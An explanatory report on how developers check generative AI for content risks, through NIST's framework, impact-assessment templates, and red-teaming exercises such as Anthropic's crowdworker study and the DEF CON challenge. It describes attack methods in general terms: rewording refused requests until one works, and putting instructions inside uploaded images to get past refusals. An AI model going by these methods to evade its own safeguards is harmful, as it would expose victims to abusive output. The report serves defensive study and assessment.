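# Red teaming, impact assessments and stakeholder feedback for generative AI content risks

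## Content risks of generative AI and how developers check for them

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from a large body of text, images, audio or video and produces new material of the same kind on request. Examples include chat assistants, image generators and voice cloners. Some of their output can hurt people. For example, a chat assistant can give dangerous advice to a user in distress, and an image generator can turn a photo of a stranger into pornography. Developers look for such output before release in two main ways. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system produce harmful or faulty output, so that the developer can record the flaws and fix them. In an impact assessment, the developer documents whom the system could affect and how, how likely and how severe each effect is, and what the developer will do about it.

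Both practices deal with content risk, which is the chance that text, images, audio or video from an AI system harms someone, considered together with how bad the harm would be. This follows the general definition in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes risk as a function of the magnitude and likelihood of harm. People often multiply the two, but NIST does not commit to that method, which can hide differences in severity. A mild insult that a chatbot repeats ten thousand times and a single sexual image of a real child could get the same score, though hardly anyone would treat them alike. NIST also warns that a risk that can't be measured properly is not necessarily low.

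NIST is a non-regulatory agency within the US Department of Commerce that works through technical standards, as Betancourt explains in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026). In January 2023 it published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (the Framework). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation writes its policies, assigns responsibility and decides how much risk it will accept. Under "map", it works out what the system is for, who will use it and whom else it could affect. Under "measure", it tests for the risks it has mapped and tracks them over time. Under "manage", it decides which risks to deal with first, deals with them, and plans for incidents. Governing applies throughout the other three functions. Most organisations would start with mapping once governance is in place, but NIST fixes no order and expects them to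 repeat the process.

In February 2026, a partnership under the US Treasury announced a framework for financial firms that adopts the four functions of NIST's voluntary framework and adds 230 controls, including audits and impact assessments. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes the new framework as voluntary too. NIST's own text is being revised. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). The current pages also use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the new term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports.

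### Twelve risks, five of them about content

NIST published the companion for generative AI in July 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and, by the count in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence* (Miller, 2024), more than 200 actions for developers to consider. NIST included only risks that had some evidence behind them at the time. Miller quotes Jessica Newman of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, who complained that several groups had asked for a category on work and the labour market and NIST did not add one.

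Seven of the twelve are mainly about something other than content:

- easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- data privacy, which covers both leaks of personal data and inferences about people
- environmental impacts, chiefly from the energy that training and use consume
- human-AI configuration, meaning that people trust a system too much or too little, or grow attached to it
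- information security: help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself
- intellectual property, such as the copying of protected works
- value chain and component integration, meaning data and models of unclear origin from other suppliers

The boundary is a matter of judgement, since weapon instructions and leaked addresses also reach people as text. The remaining five are entirely about content.

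Dangerous, violent or hateful content includes threats, incitement, hate speech and encouragement to self-harm or crime. A clear example is a chatbot that recommends self-harm to someone in a crisis. People in crisis may well turn to chatbots, and NIST points to studies in which users disclosed mental health problems to chatbots and reacted badly to unhelpful replies.

NIST's category of obscene, degrading and abusive content includes synthetic child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. NIST gives the example of websites and apps that generate such images, which by 2024 had moved out of niche forums and become mainstream, automated businesses.

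Information integrity concerns whether people can tell fact from fiction and trace a claim to its origin. A synthetic picture of an explosion at the Pentagon went viral and briefly pushed down the US stock market.

Confabulation, often called hallucination, is false content that a system states confidently. It happens because a language model predicts the next word from the statistics of its training data, and a likely continuation may be false. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records leading a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

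A system shows harmful bias when it amplifies stereotypes or works worse for some groups than for others. Image generators of the time underrepresented women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when users asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges.

All these examples date from 2024 or earlier, and current systems may do better or worse on any of them. The distinction NIST draws in a footnote between malfunction and misuse is more durable. NIST classes confabulation, bias and dangerous recommendations as malfunction, and abusive imagery and threats to information integrity as misuse, though it acknowledges that some risks fit both categories. Testers can often expose a malfunction with an ordinary request, but they can find misuse risks only by trying what an abuser would try.

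### A chat assistant that edits photographs

Pellam, an invented company, has a chat assistant that answers only in text. Pellam wants to add photo editing, which would let a user upload a picture, type what should change, and get a new picture back. Most people will use it to remove strangers from a beach photo or repair a grandparent's wedding portrait.

The same feature will accept a photograph of a colleague and a request to undress her. It will accept a photograph of a politician and a request to put him in handcuffs, or a picture of a family and a request to add a racist caption. Two further problems need no bad intent. A user who asks for a more professional portrait may get back lighter skin that she did not ask for. And a user who sharpens a blurred photograph may get an invented face or number plate and take it for what the camera saw. (Invention as such is no fault here. NIST notes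 that in images, audio and video people often want non-factual content, so the same output can be a success for one user and a falsehood for another.)

Photo editing is a hard case because of the colleague, who never opened the app or agreed to its terms and may not learn that the picture exists. NIST notes more generally that the communities a system may harm are not always its direct users. Volume makes the problem worse, because even a failure rate that would look excellent in a test report can produce many harmful images. If Pellam's users make two million edits a day and one edit in 100,000 yields a sexual image of a real person, the feature produces 20 such images a day, or about 7,300 a year.

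### From harmful output to harm

An output harms someone only when a person sees it, believes it, shares it or acts on it. NIST describes confabulation as a sequence in which the system confidently states a falsehood, a user believes it, and the user then acts on it or passes it along. A doctor who checks the summary against the record breaks this sequence. The Pentagon picture moved the market because people saw it and briefly believed it was real.

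Intimate imagery causes harm in far fewer steps. The person who requests the picture sees it immediately, and it can humiliate the woman in it even if every viewer knows it is fake. NIST lists declining mental health, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts among the consequences of making and spreading such images. Synthetic child abuse material that resembles no particular child also does harm because it takes up the time of people looking for real victims.

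The definition of an AI incident that NIST adopts covers only the last stage of this sequence, when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributes, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. Examples include harm to someone's physical or mental health, a violation of human rights, and damage to property or communities. A vile picture that a filter deletes before anyone receives it has hurt nobody, so it isn't an incident under this definition, though it should still worry the developer.

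Whether something counts as harm also depends on what it is compared with, and for bias that comparison is disputed. If a system serves speakers of one language badly and speakers of another well, but both better than having no system would, people disagree about whether it has harmed the first group. NIST avoids this dispute by choosing examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would be without any AI, such as when people wrongly trust a system to work equally well for everyone.

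Tests mostly count outputs. To assess the risk, a developer must also estimate how many people would encounter an output, what they would do with it and how severe the resulting harm would be.

### Five kinds of check

Developers and commentators often use "testing", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. It helps to sort the checks by what goes in and what comes out.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out |
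|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of requests and a rule for scoring the answers | A score that allows comparison between versions or models |
| Red teaming | People or programs trying to provoke harmful output | Examples of failures and of how they came about |
| Field testing | Users at ordinary tasks, in conditions close to real use | Observations of what people do with the output, and how often trouble arises |
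| Impact assessment | Plans, past incidents, test results and the views of people outside the team | A document on who could suffer, how likely and severe each harm is, and what the developer will do |
| Outside audit | The developer's records and, at best, access to the system | An independent judgement on whether the developer's claims hold |

Pellam might build a benchmark of a few thousand photographs, each paired with a request, and run every new version of the editor on it. The benchmark is easy to rerun, but it covers only the cases its makers thought of. NIST cautions that benchmark results may not carry over to real conditions, partly because models are sensitive to small changes in wording and people use them in many different settings.

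When the editor refuses a blunt request, red teamers rephrase it until an attempt succeeds or they run out of ideas. A single success proves that a failure is possible, but Pellam can learn very little from it about how often the failure will occur in use. The attack success rate (the share of red-team attempts that a judge counts as harmful) is no better for this purpose, because the attempts come from people who are trying to get harmful output.

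In a field test, participants edit their own photographs without trying to cause harm, while researchers observe what they make, believe and share. According to NIST, such tests can yield estimates of how likely a risk is in real interactions if the groups are large. However, they are likely to miss rare abuse. If one edit in 100,000 is abusive, a trial of 1,000 edits has about a 1% chance of including at least one. Volunteers who have consented to being observed are also unlikely to make abusive edits, such as fake nude images of a colleague, in front of researchers.

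Developers can begin an impact assessment without prompting the model. In subcategory MAP 5.1 (a subcategory is one numbered outcome in the Framework), NIST asks organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify. It lists expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outside the team as possible bases for these estimates. Of the five checks, only the impact assessment estimates risk in NIST's sense, which combines likelihood and magnitude. It is also the easiest to fill with guesses, and its quality depends heavily on information from the other checks.

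Outside auditors examine the developer's work more than the model. According to NIST, independent review can make testing more effective and offset internal bias and conflicts of interest. For regular assessments, however, the NIST Framework accepts internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system as an alternative to independent assessors.

In practice the checks overlap. An outside contractor who attacks the editor is red teaming, whoever pays, while one who reviews Pellam's red-team records is auditing. Prompts that succeeded in one round of red teaming often make a good benchmark for the next version.

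### When each check takes place

Pellam should start its impact assessment at the design stage, before there is a system to attack and while plans are still easy to change. It should also use focus groups and surveys at this stage. NIST observes that organisations use them mostly in early development, and the Framework's GOVERN 5.1 subcategory calls for policies on collecting such feedback from outside the team. According to NIST, an organisation should know enough by the end of mapping to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Pellam could decide at this point to leave out edits to people's bodies and clothing.

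Developers run benchmarks on each version of the system during development. Red teaming requires a working system, ideally with its safeguards in place (a safeguard is anything that prevents or blocks harmful output, such as a filter), and should happen early enough for engineers to fix the problems testers find. A field test and an outside audit take place in the last weeks or months before release. Pellam then updates the assessment with all the results and checks the risk that remains with the safeguards in place (the residual risk) against the amount it has decided to accept (its risk tolerance). NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, within the law.

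NIST recommends testing AI systems regularly in operation as well as beforehand, because laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real settings, and some risks are latent at first and grow as a system changes. After release, Pellam therefore monitors complaints and incident reports, brings red teamers back when it changes the model, and revises its estimate of one in 100,000 once it has real edits to count. If severe harms are occurring, NIST advises halting development and deployment safely until the organisation can manage the risk.

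## How an impact assessment is carried out before release

An impact assessment usually starts as a form that the product team fills in and somebody else approves. Three published instruments differ in what the form contains and who has to approve it. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), gives guidance to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Microsoft (2022) wrote its Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template for its own teams and then released it to the public. Canadian federal departments that automate administrative decisions must answer the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. NIST's Generative AI Profile also suggests impact assessments of generated content (action MS-3.3-001). None of the three instruments is specific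 to photo editing, but Pellam could take most of its steps from them.

### Describing the system and its uses

The team first describes in plain language what it is building, for whom, and in which countries and languages it will be available. Microsoft's form also has a space for models that come from other systems. This matters to Pellam because a photo editor built on another company's image model inherits that model's weaknesses.

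The team next considers how the system might be used. In the companion guide to the template, Microsoft (2022) advises teams to list every use they can think of, however outlandish, before sorting them into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuse. An intended use is one the team designs and tests for, described by who is using the system, for what, and where. An unsupported use is foreseeable, but the team hasn't designed or evaluated the system for it. Misuse includes both deliberate harm and honest mistakes. The guide's running example is an invented system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital. Allocating beds is an intended use, an insurer denying claims for stays longer than predicted is an unsupported use, and a staff member hacking in to change the nurses' shifts is misuse.

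For Pellam, removing strangers from a beach photo is an intended use, sharpening a blurred number plate to identify a driver is an unsupported use, and undressing a colleague in a photo is misuse. These categories help the team choose safeguards later. A warning that the editor invents detail may well stop someone who wants the correct number plate, but it will not stop someone who wants to undress a colleague, because that person is knowingly asking for a fake image.

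In the standard's January 2025 final draft, ISO (2025) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse more narrowly, as unintended use that can result from the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". Pellam could argue only weakly that a harasser is not an intended user, because a harasser has an ordinary account and uses the feature through the ordinary screen. Microsoft avoids the problem by listing malicious actors among the people a team must consider.

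Misuse is common enough to belong in the main body of an impact assessment. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) includes an analysis of a public database of AI incidents. Unreliable models played a part in more than half of the cases, and irresponsible or unintended use, or overreliance, played a part in 30.9%. Both kinds of failure were present in 15.1%. These are shares of reported incidents, so they don't measure how often misuse occurs per user or per request. Still, a team that considered only how its system might fail at its intended task would have missed a cause in nearly a third of the cases.

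### Who could be hurt, and how

Microsoft's guide has ten prompts for finding stakeholders and recommends at least one entry for each. Six concern people who interact with the system directly, such as users, the people it evaluates, the staff who oversee it and malicious actors. The other four concern people who don't interact with it: bystanders, families and other associates, affected communities, and regulators and civil society groups.

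Pellam's list would include the colleague in the photograph, her partner and children, teenagers whose classmates have the app, and politicians. It should also include Pellam's own moderators, who will have to look at the pictures that users report. For each stakeholder, the team writes down possible benefits and harms in a separate row. The colleague's benefits column stays empty, which the guide explicitly allows. Separate rows make it clear that she gains nothing, whereas in a single total for the whole feature, the pleasure of a million holidaymakers could easily outweigh her humiliation.

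A harm on this list is still only a phrase, such as "non-consensual imagery". A scenario is more useful. For example:

A man copies a photograph from a colleague's public profile and uses the image editor to try to undress her. The editor blocks the request. He rewords it several times and gets a nude image, which he posts in a group chat at work. She hears about it from a friend two weeks later and asks Pellam to delete the picture, which by then is on thirty phones.

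Pellam could intervene at each step, from the upload and the repeated requests to the finished image and the complaint. The scenario also shows that deletion by Pellam comes too late to help much. Microsoft's suggestions for developing such scenarios include thinking like a hacker, considering what a non-expert might assume, and imagining a very negative news story about the system. Microsoft also asks teams whether the consequences would be worse for marginalised groups.

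### Rating likelihood and severity

Suppose Pellam's team rates each scenario from 1 to 5 for severity and from 1 to 5 for likelihood, and multiplies the two. Non-consensual intimate imagery gets 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood, because edits very rarely produce it. Mild stereotyping, such as the professional portrait with lighter skin, gets 2 for severity and 5 for likelihood. Both score 10, so a team that ranks scenarios by score and has time for one fix might pick the easier one.

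The first problem is multiplying the grades. They are ranks, so a severity of 5 isn't necessarily two and a half times as bad as a severity of 2. If the team counted the top severity grade as 100 instead, the intimate images would score 200 and the stereotyping would still score 10, even though nothing about the editor had changed.

A less obvious fault is that the likelihood grade has no unit, such as per edit or per year. An intimate image may be very unlikely in any one edit but almost certain to occur somewhere in the first week. Two careful teams that expect the same outcomes could therefore grade the risk differently. A team that considers single edits would write 2, for a score of 10, while a team that considers the first year would write 5, for a score of 25.

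Pellam can avoid some of this by keeping the likelihood and severity grades separate and using severity alone to decide who must review a scenario. Microsoft's template works roughly this way. Teams answer yes or no to whether use or misuse could cause significant physical or psychological injury, threaten human rights, or seriously affect someone's legal position or life opportunities. They don't score likelihood or severity, and a single yes sends the system to the company's Office of Responsible AI. The colleague's case clearly qualifies, however rare it is. However, almost any general-purpose system could injure someone, so the office may receive many reports. In the hospital example, the team concluded that every use on its list was sensitive.

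### Forty images a day

Wherever the team can, it should replace the likelihood grade with a count. Suppose users make 2 million edits a day, 0.05% of them are attempts to produce abusive images, and 4% of those attempts succeed:

2,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.04 = 40 abusive images a day

This is one edit in 50,000, or about 14,600 images a year. The rate is twice the one assumed for Pellam earlier, which suggests how uncertain such figures are. If 1% of edits lighten someone's skin unasked, that will happen 20,000 times a day. These counts show that the two problems aren't equivalent, but not which one matters more.

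Pellam could estimate some of these inputs much better than others before release. It can forecast the number of edits from its existing assistant's traffic and a limited trial, probably to within a factor of about two. It can measure a success rate by having red teamers attack the finished editor, although real abusers may be more persistent or use tricks the testers didn't try.

The share of abusive attempts is mostly a guess. Pellam could check how often people ask the text assistant for sexual material about real people, and what happened with similar apps. But a photo editor will attract some users who had no reason to use the text assistant, and one popular post about a working trick could suddenly raise both the number of attempts and their success rate. NIST acknowledges that even known risks can be hard to estimate because users, uses and outputs vary so widely, and because the science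 of measuring AI is immature.

The entry in the form should therefore be a range. With 1 to 3 million edits a day, an abusive share between 0.01% and 0.2%, and a success rate between 2% and 8%, the result is anywhere from 2 to 480 images a day. Most of the spread comes from the abusive share, which varies by a factor of 20, while volume varies by a factor of 3 and success by a factor of 4. Pellam should therefore measure the abusive share first once the feature is live. At 1,000 abusive attempts a day, the safeguards must let fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeed to keep the result below one image a day.

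### Safeguards, residual risk and sign-off

On Microsoft's form, the team gathers all the harms it has found into one table, with its first ideas for dealing with each. It then discusses any unmitigated harms with potential reviewers. The guide suggests standard remedies, such as a watermark to signal that a synthetic voice is AI-generated, but Pellam would have to check that they fit. A watermark might help with the politician in handcuffs but does little for the colleague.

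Pellam might refuse requests to undress people, run a second check on every finished image, and suspend accounts after repeated attempts. If the check on finished images catches 90% of the harmful images that would otherwise get through, the number falls from 40 a day to 4, or about 1,460 a year. The assessment should report this residual risk as a number, with a range and the assumptions behind it, because "low after mitigation" would hide that Pellam still expects to harm several people a day.

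Somebody then has to accept that number. Signing Microsoft's form means, at minimum, that the product manager verifies the assessment is complete and the reviewer confirms it benefited from collaboration and different kinds of expertise within the team. Either could sign in good faith while thinking the feature is a bad idea, so their signatures don't quite amount to accepting the number. Pellam would do better to have an executive with the power to stop the launch sign a sentence such as "I accept an estimated 4 abusive images a day".

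A New Zealand example gives some idea of who signs Microsoft's template in practice. Whitman, Atkinson and Garland completed it for GovGPT, a pilot chatbot for government information. Their jobs covered information security and AI governance, technical solutions, and business analysis and prompt engineering. They named two reviewers, the head of AI and a senior lawyer who was also the privacy officer. Including legal and privacy expertise was good, but none of the five job titles suggests an outsider or a member of the public.

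Timing is also a problem. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) requires teams to secure all approvals before development starts, when they have no system to test and every success rate is a guess. Teams therefore need to revisit the assessment later. Microsoft requires them to update it before each new release stage, whenever they add an intended use, and at least once a year. ISO's draft standard recommends reassessment before any significant change to the system, its data, its users or the law that applies to it. Pellam should set its first review for a few weeks after launch, when it can replace its weakest guess with a count of the requests the editor refuses.

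### How the three instruments differ

| | ISO/IEC 42005 | Microsoft's template | Canada's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | The system, its data and models, where it will run, affected parties, benefits and harms, failures and foreseeable misuse | Purpose, intended uses, benefits and harms for each stakeholder, failures, misuse, safeguards | 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation |
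| Rating | The organisation sets its own thresholds and impact scales | No score, but yes-or-no triggers for sensitive uses | Points, which convert to one of four impact levels |
| Approval | The organisation assigns responsibility for approvals and escalation | The product manager at minimum, plus any reviewers the company's process requires | The department, after consulting its lawyers and privacy officials |
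| Repetition | Throughout the life cycle and when circumstances change | At least yearly, for new uses and before each release stage | At the start of design, again before production, then on a schedule and after changes |
| Publication | No general duty to publish | Not part of the form | Mandatory, on a government website |

The ISO standard is the loosest of the three. The published edition (ISO, 2025) includes a sample template, but the standard as a whole is guidance on how to build a process, so two companies could both follow it and end up with very different forms. The draft also allows an organisation to begin with a shorter assessment to decide whether a system needs the full one. This saves work on simple systems such as spelling checkers, but it makes the shorter assessment the most important document in the process, because a system that passes it may never get a closer look.

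Canada's questionnaire allows much less choice. The risk questions carry up to 169 points, with 55 for data, 52 for impact on people and the environment, and the rest for the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The mitigation questions carry up to 77 points, and a department deducts 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of these. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines an impact level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). Higher levels bring stricter duties on matters such as peer review and human involvement.

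Fixed rules make scores comparable, but the cut-offs can have odd effects. A system with 48 risk points, or 28% of the maximum, is at Level II. If it has 62 mitigation points, it qualifies for a deduction that lowers its score to 24% and moves it to Level I, but with 61 points it stays at Level II. At the lower end, weak safeguards may make no difference to a system's level. One completed assessment in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a system for managing a claims workload a risk score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score is far too low for a deduction, but the system is still at Level I, where the tool requires no peer review.

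The rule for missing information is more worrying. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit. But on risk questions, a department that hasn't found out whether its system could cause lasting harm may get a lower risk score than one that has. It can correct this in the second round before production, if someone has looked into the question by then.

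Pellam could not use the Canadian form as it stands, because the questions are about decisions such as granting a benefit, and a photo editor makes no such decisions. But it could publish its assessment, as Canada does. The World Privacy Forum interviewed an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand which algorithmic systems the immigration agency uses and how they affect his clients' cases. Outsiders cannot do this with an assessment that a company keeps private.

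### Harms nobody imagined

All these forms depend on what the people filling them in can think of. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) use the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's phrase "failure of imagination" to mean a picture of the future too limited to capture what actually happens. They looked for such failures in 35 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2020, a major machine-learning conference that had begun to require statements on possible misuse and the consequences of failure.

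Many of the statements were of little use. Some researchers counted only benefits to companies or governments, and treated harm as something that happens in wars and mass disasters. Some attributed bad intentions only to users. Others wrote what amounted to a sales pitch, declared that theoretical work was exempt, or argued that the benefits outweighed the risks without examining the risks. In the better statements, researchers admitted uncertainty, gave concrete scenarios or asked whether their own safeguards might do harm.

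The study is limited as evidence about companies. It covers a small set of papers that were online before a deadline, and it identifies themes without counting how common each one was. Its subjects were researchers writing about methods, with no product to launch. Still, the mistakes are familiar, and Pellam's team could easily make one by writing "We only provide the tool" in its own assessment.

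Boyarskaya and colleagues doubt that a longer checklist is enough. Checklists tend to be general and to miss differences between technologies and between the people they affect, and they may even narrow what a team considers. The researchers give the example of sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. Developers first built them for product reviews, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent, a use that a team working from a checklist about product reviews would probably not have considered. The researchers recommend involving people whom the system may affect, along with experts such as social workers, both when the team designs the system and when it responds to problems. For Pellam, this could mean asking people who support victims of image abuse what usually happens after a picture gets out.

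The team can also reduce how much it needs to foresee by using an allow list, which permits only edits Pellam has examined, such as removing objects or correcting colours. A request nobody foresaw is then refused, whereas a block list would let it through because Pellam had not thought to forbid it. Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that the uses a developer considers safe may not serve everyone. For example, the feature would be useless to a woman who wants to remove a scar from her own portrait if the list left out that edit.

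Even an imaginative team can foresee only some of a technology's consequences at the start. David Collingridge's dilemma of control is that a technology is easy to change early on, when its consequences are hard to foresee, but slow and expensive to change by the time they are apparent. This is the strongest reason for the team to keep revising the assessment.

### Authors who want to ship

The people who built a new feature usually know the most about it, so it makes sense for them to write the assessment. But they also want to release it, and they soon learn which answers cause delays. It is easy for them to rate a risk as "unlikely" when nobody can check the rating. After a few rounds, the assessment can become a formality, with answers copied from the previous year.

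A dispute over Meta's internal reviews made this worry public. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* described internal documents about a new process in which a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI system. The system would identify the risks and set requirements, and the team itself would verify before launch that it had met those requirements. Meta was considering automation even for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. A former employee objected that "engineers are not privacy experts". The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* reports that, according to the documents, 90% of reviews would be automated. It also reports Meta's statement that products in the European Union would keep a separate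 review process.

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the details to Fortune (2025). It said it used technology for consistency in low-risk decisions and relied on human expertise for "novel or complex issues". Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that there had been "unfortunate mischaracterizations". Meta's position was that the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews.

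Later events only partly fit that position. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, according to a Business Insider account cited in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* (Radical Compliance) puts the reported number at more than 100. Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for products, explained that technology could now handle routine processes. People clearly lost work to the automated process, though possibly only routine work disappeared and experts still review every hard case. By March 2026 AI was at the core of Meta's risk review, according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). The AI finds relevant legal requirements, fills in documentation in advance and flags possible problems during development. Protti maintains that this strengthens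 expert decisions and makes the company's standards more consistent.

Meta's position has some merit. A tired, overloaded human reviewer can also approve things without proper scrutiny, and an automated check at least applies the same rules every time. The system's draft may include harms the team would have missed. But a team that only has to accept a draft may never think the scenarios through, which is a large part of an assessment's purpose.

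The most important question is who decides that a project is low-risk. If the rating depends on the product team's answers, a team that fails to imagine a harm, or chooses not to mention it, also keeps the project away from the human experts who might have spotted it. One person might describe Pellam's photo editor as a small addition to an existing assistant, and another as a novel feature that makes sexual images of strangers possible. Pellam could guard against this by having someone with no stake in the launch reread a random sample of the assessments marked low-risk, with the authority to reopen them.

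## How people red-team a generative AI system

Pellam's assumption that 4% of abusive attempts will succeed remains a guess until red teamers have attacked the editor.

The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for people who modelled Soviet behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Computer security adopted the idea, and AI developers borrowed it from there. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes four steps that most exercises on generative AI follow: the organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to fix problems and test later models. This outline leaves open many choices, most of which affect what the testers find.

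### Choosing a harm and a person to imitate

Microsoft's AI red team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team's paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), recommends starting from possible real-world damage and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. A team that starts from a favourite technique can easily spend time on an attack that no user has reason to try. The system's abilities also narrow the search. For example, there is little point in sending encoded requests to a small model that can't read encoded text.

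The team then decides which users to imitate. Microsoft's testers play both ordinary and hostile users, and they think a harmful output is probably worse when someone gets it by accident. In one operation, they looked for stereotypes in an image generator's responses to innocent requests, so they didn't try to defeat any safeguards. They asked for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without mentioning gender, then generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the genders by hand.

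Pellam needs both kinds of tester. Someone playing a harasser has no reason to ask for a more professional portrait, so they would probably never discover that the editor lightens people's skin.

OpenAI pairs each area of testing with a question about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what", according to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and outside testers then refine or widen them. OpenAI prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for the language model GPT-4, but was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. A lack of findings in an area that is not on the list is not evidence that the system is safe in that area.

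### Which version to attack

The same harmful picture can mean different things depending on which version of the system produced it. Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access, which for Pellam would work roughly as follows:

| Version | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do before anyone restrains it | Its full ability, since such models are harder to use, and the safety of the final product |
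| Model with some safeguards | Whether it refuses bad requests, while engineers can still change its training | Filters and other protections around the model |
| Nearly finished product | Whether the model and the filters work together | Account suspensions and monitoring, which may not be running yet |
| Released product | How all the protections perform in normal use | The chance to fix problems before users meet them |

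If the bare model produces a nude image of a test subject, Pellam learns that it depends entirely on its other safeguards, whereas a nude image from the finished editor means those safeguards have failed. A report is therefore hard to use if it doesn't identify which version was tested. A finding from an early model may also be obsolete by launch.

Testing only the model can also miss problems in the product around it. In a Microsoft operation on a video-processing service, Bullwinkel and colleagues found an outdated component, unrelated to the AI, that could have let an attacker reach internal resources. In another operation, a model that accepts both text and pictures usually refused text requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions were in the picture. Pellam's testers should check for this, since every user of a photo editor uploads a picture.

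### A crowd of 324 workers

NIST's Generative AI Profile distinguishes red teams of the general public, of experts, and of both, and also allows for teams in which AI does some of the attacking. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise with non-specialists, which the AI company Anthropic ran between November 2021 and June 2022. Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and collected 38,961 attacks on text assistants.

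Each worker chose a topic and tried to get the assistant to say something harmful, usually within four turns of conversation. At every turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This doubled the chances of catching a harmful reply and produced data for training a model to score harmlessness. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations.

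The workers didn't know which version of the assistant they had. The researchers tested three sizes of model, each in four versions:

- a plain model
- a model whose prompt contained examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a model that wrote 16 replies, from which a scoring system kept the least harmful
- a model that the researchers had trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless

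The version that selected from 16 replies was the hardest to attack, though partly because it tended to be evasive. The version trained with human feedback was harder to attack at larger sizes. The example conversations made little difference, which surprised the researchers because the same method had worked well in their earlier tests with fixed prompts. People who adapt to the answers can evidently find weaknesses that fixed prompts miss.

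The search was narrower than the number of attacks suggests. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Because they were paid per task, some workers saved time by reusing a template with different words. The researchers checked whether the most prolific workers had distorted the comparison between models and found no significant effect, but that check could not reveal kinds of attack that nobody tried.

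The published data had some conspicuous gaps. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain malicious code, although the models had learned from computer code as well as prose. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, also found a successful type of role-play attack that the data lacked. Ganguli and colleagues had kept the instructions fairly open to encourage creativity, and they acknowledged that they didn't know how open the instructions should be.

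### Fifty minutes in Las Vegas

The best-known exercise with the general public took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas. Mislove's White House statement, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), calls it the first public event of its kind. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested language models from eight organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each participant had fifty minutes, according to the CyberScoop headline *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*.

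Participants held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics and submitted 2,702 attempts for judging, according to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* reports that judges accepted 76% of submissions that aimed for faulty mathematics, 61% for false geography, 45% for false legal information and 20% for excusing human rights violations. These are shares of submitted attempts, not of ordinary conversations.

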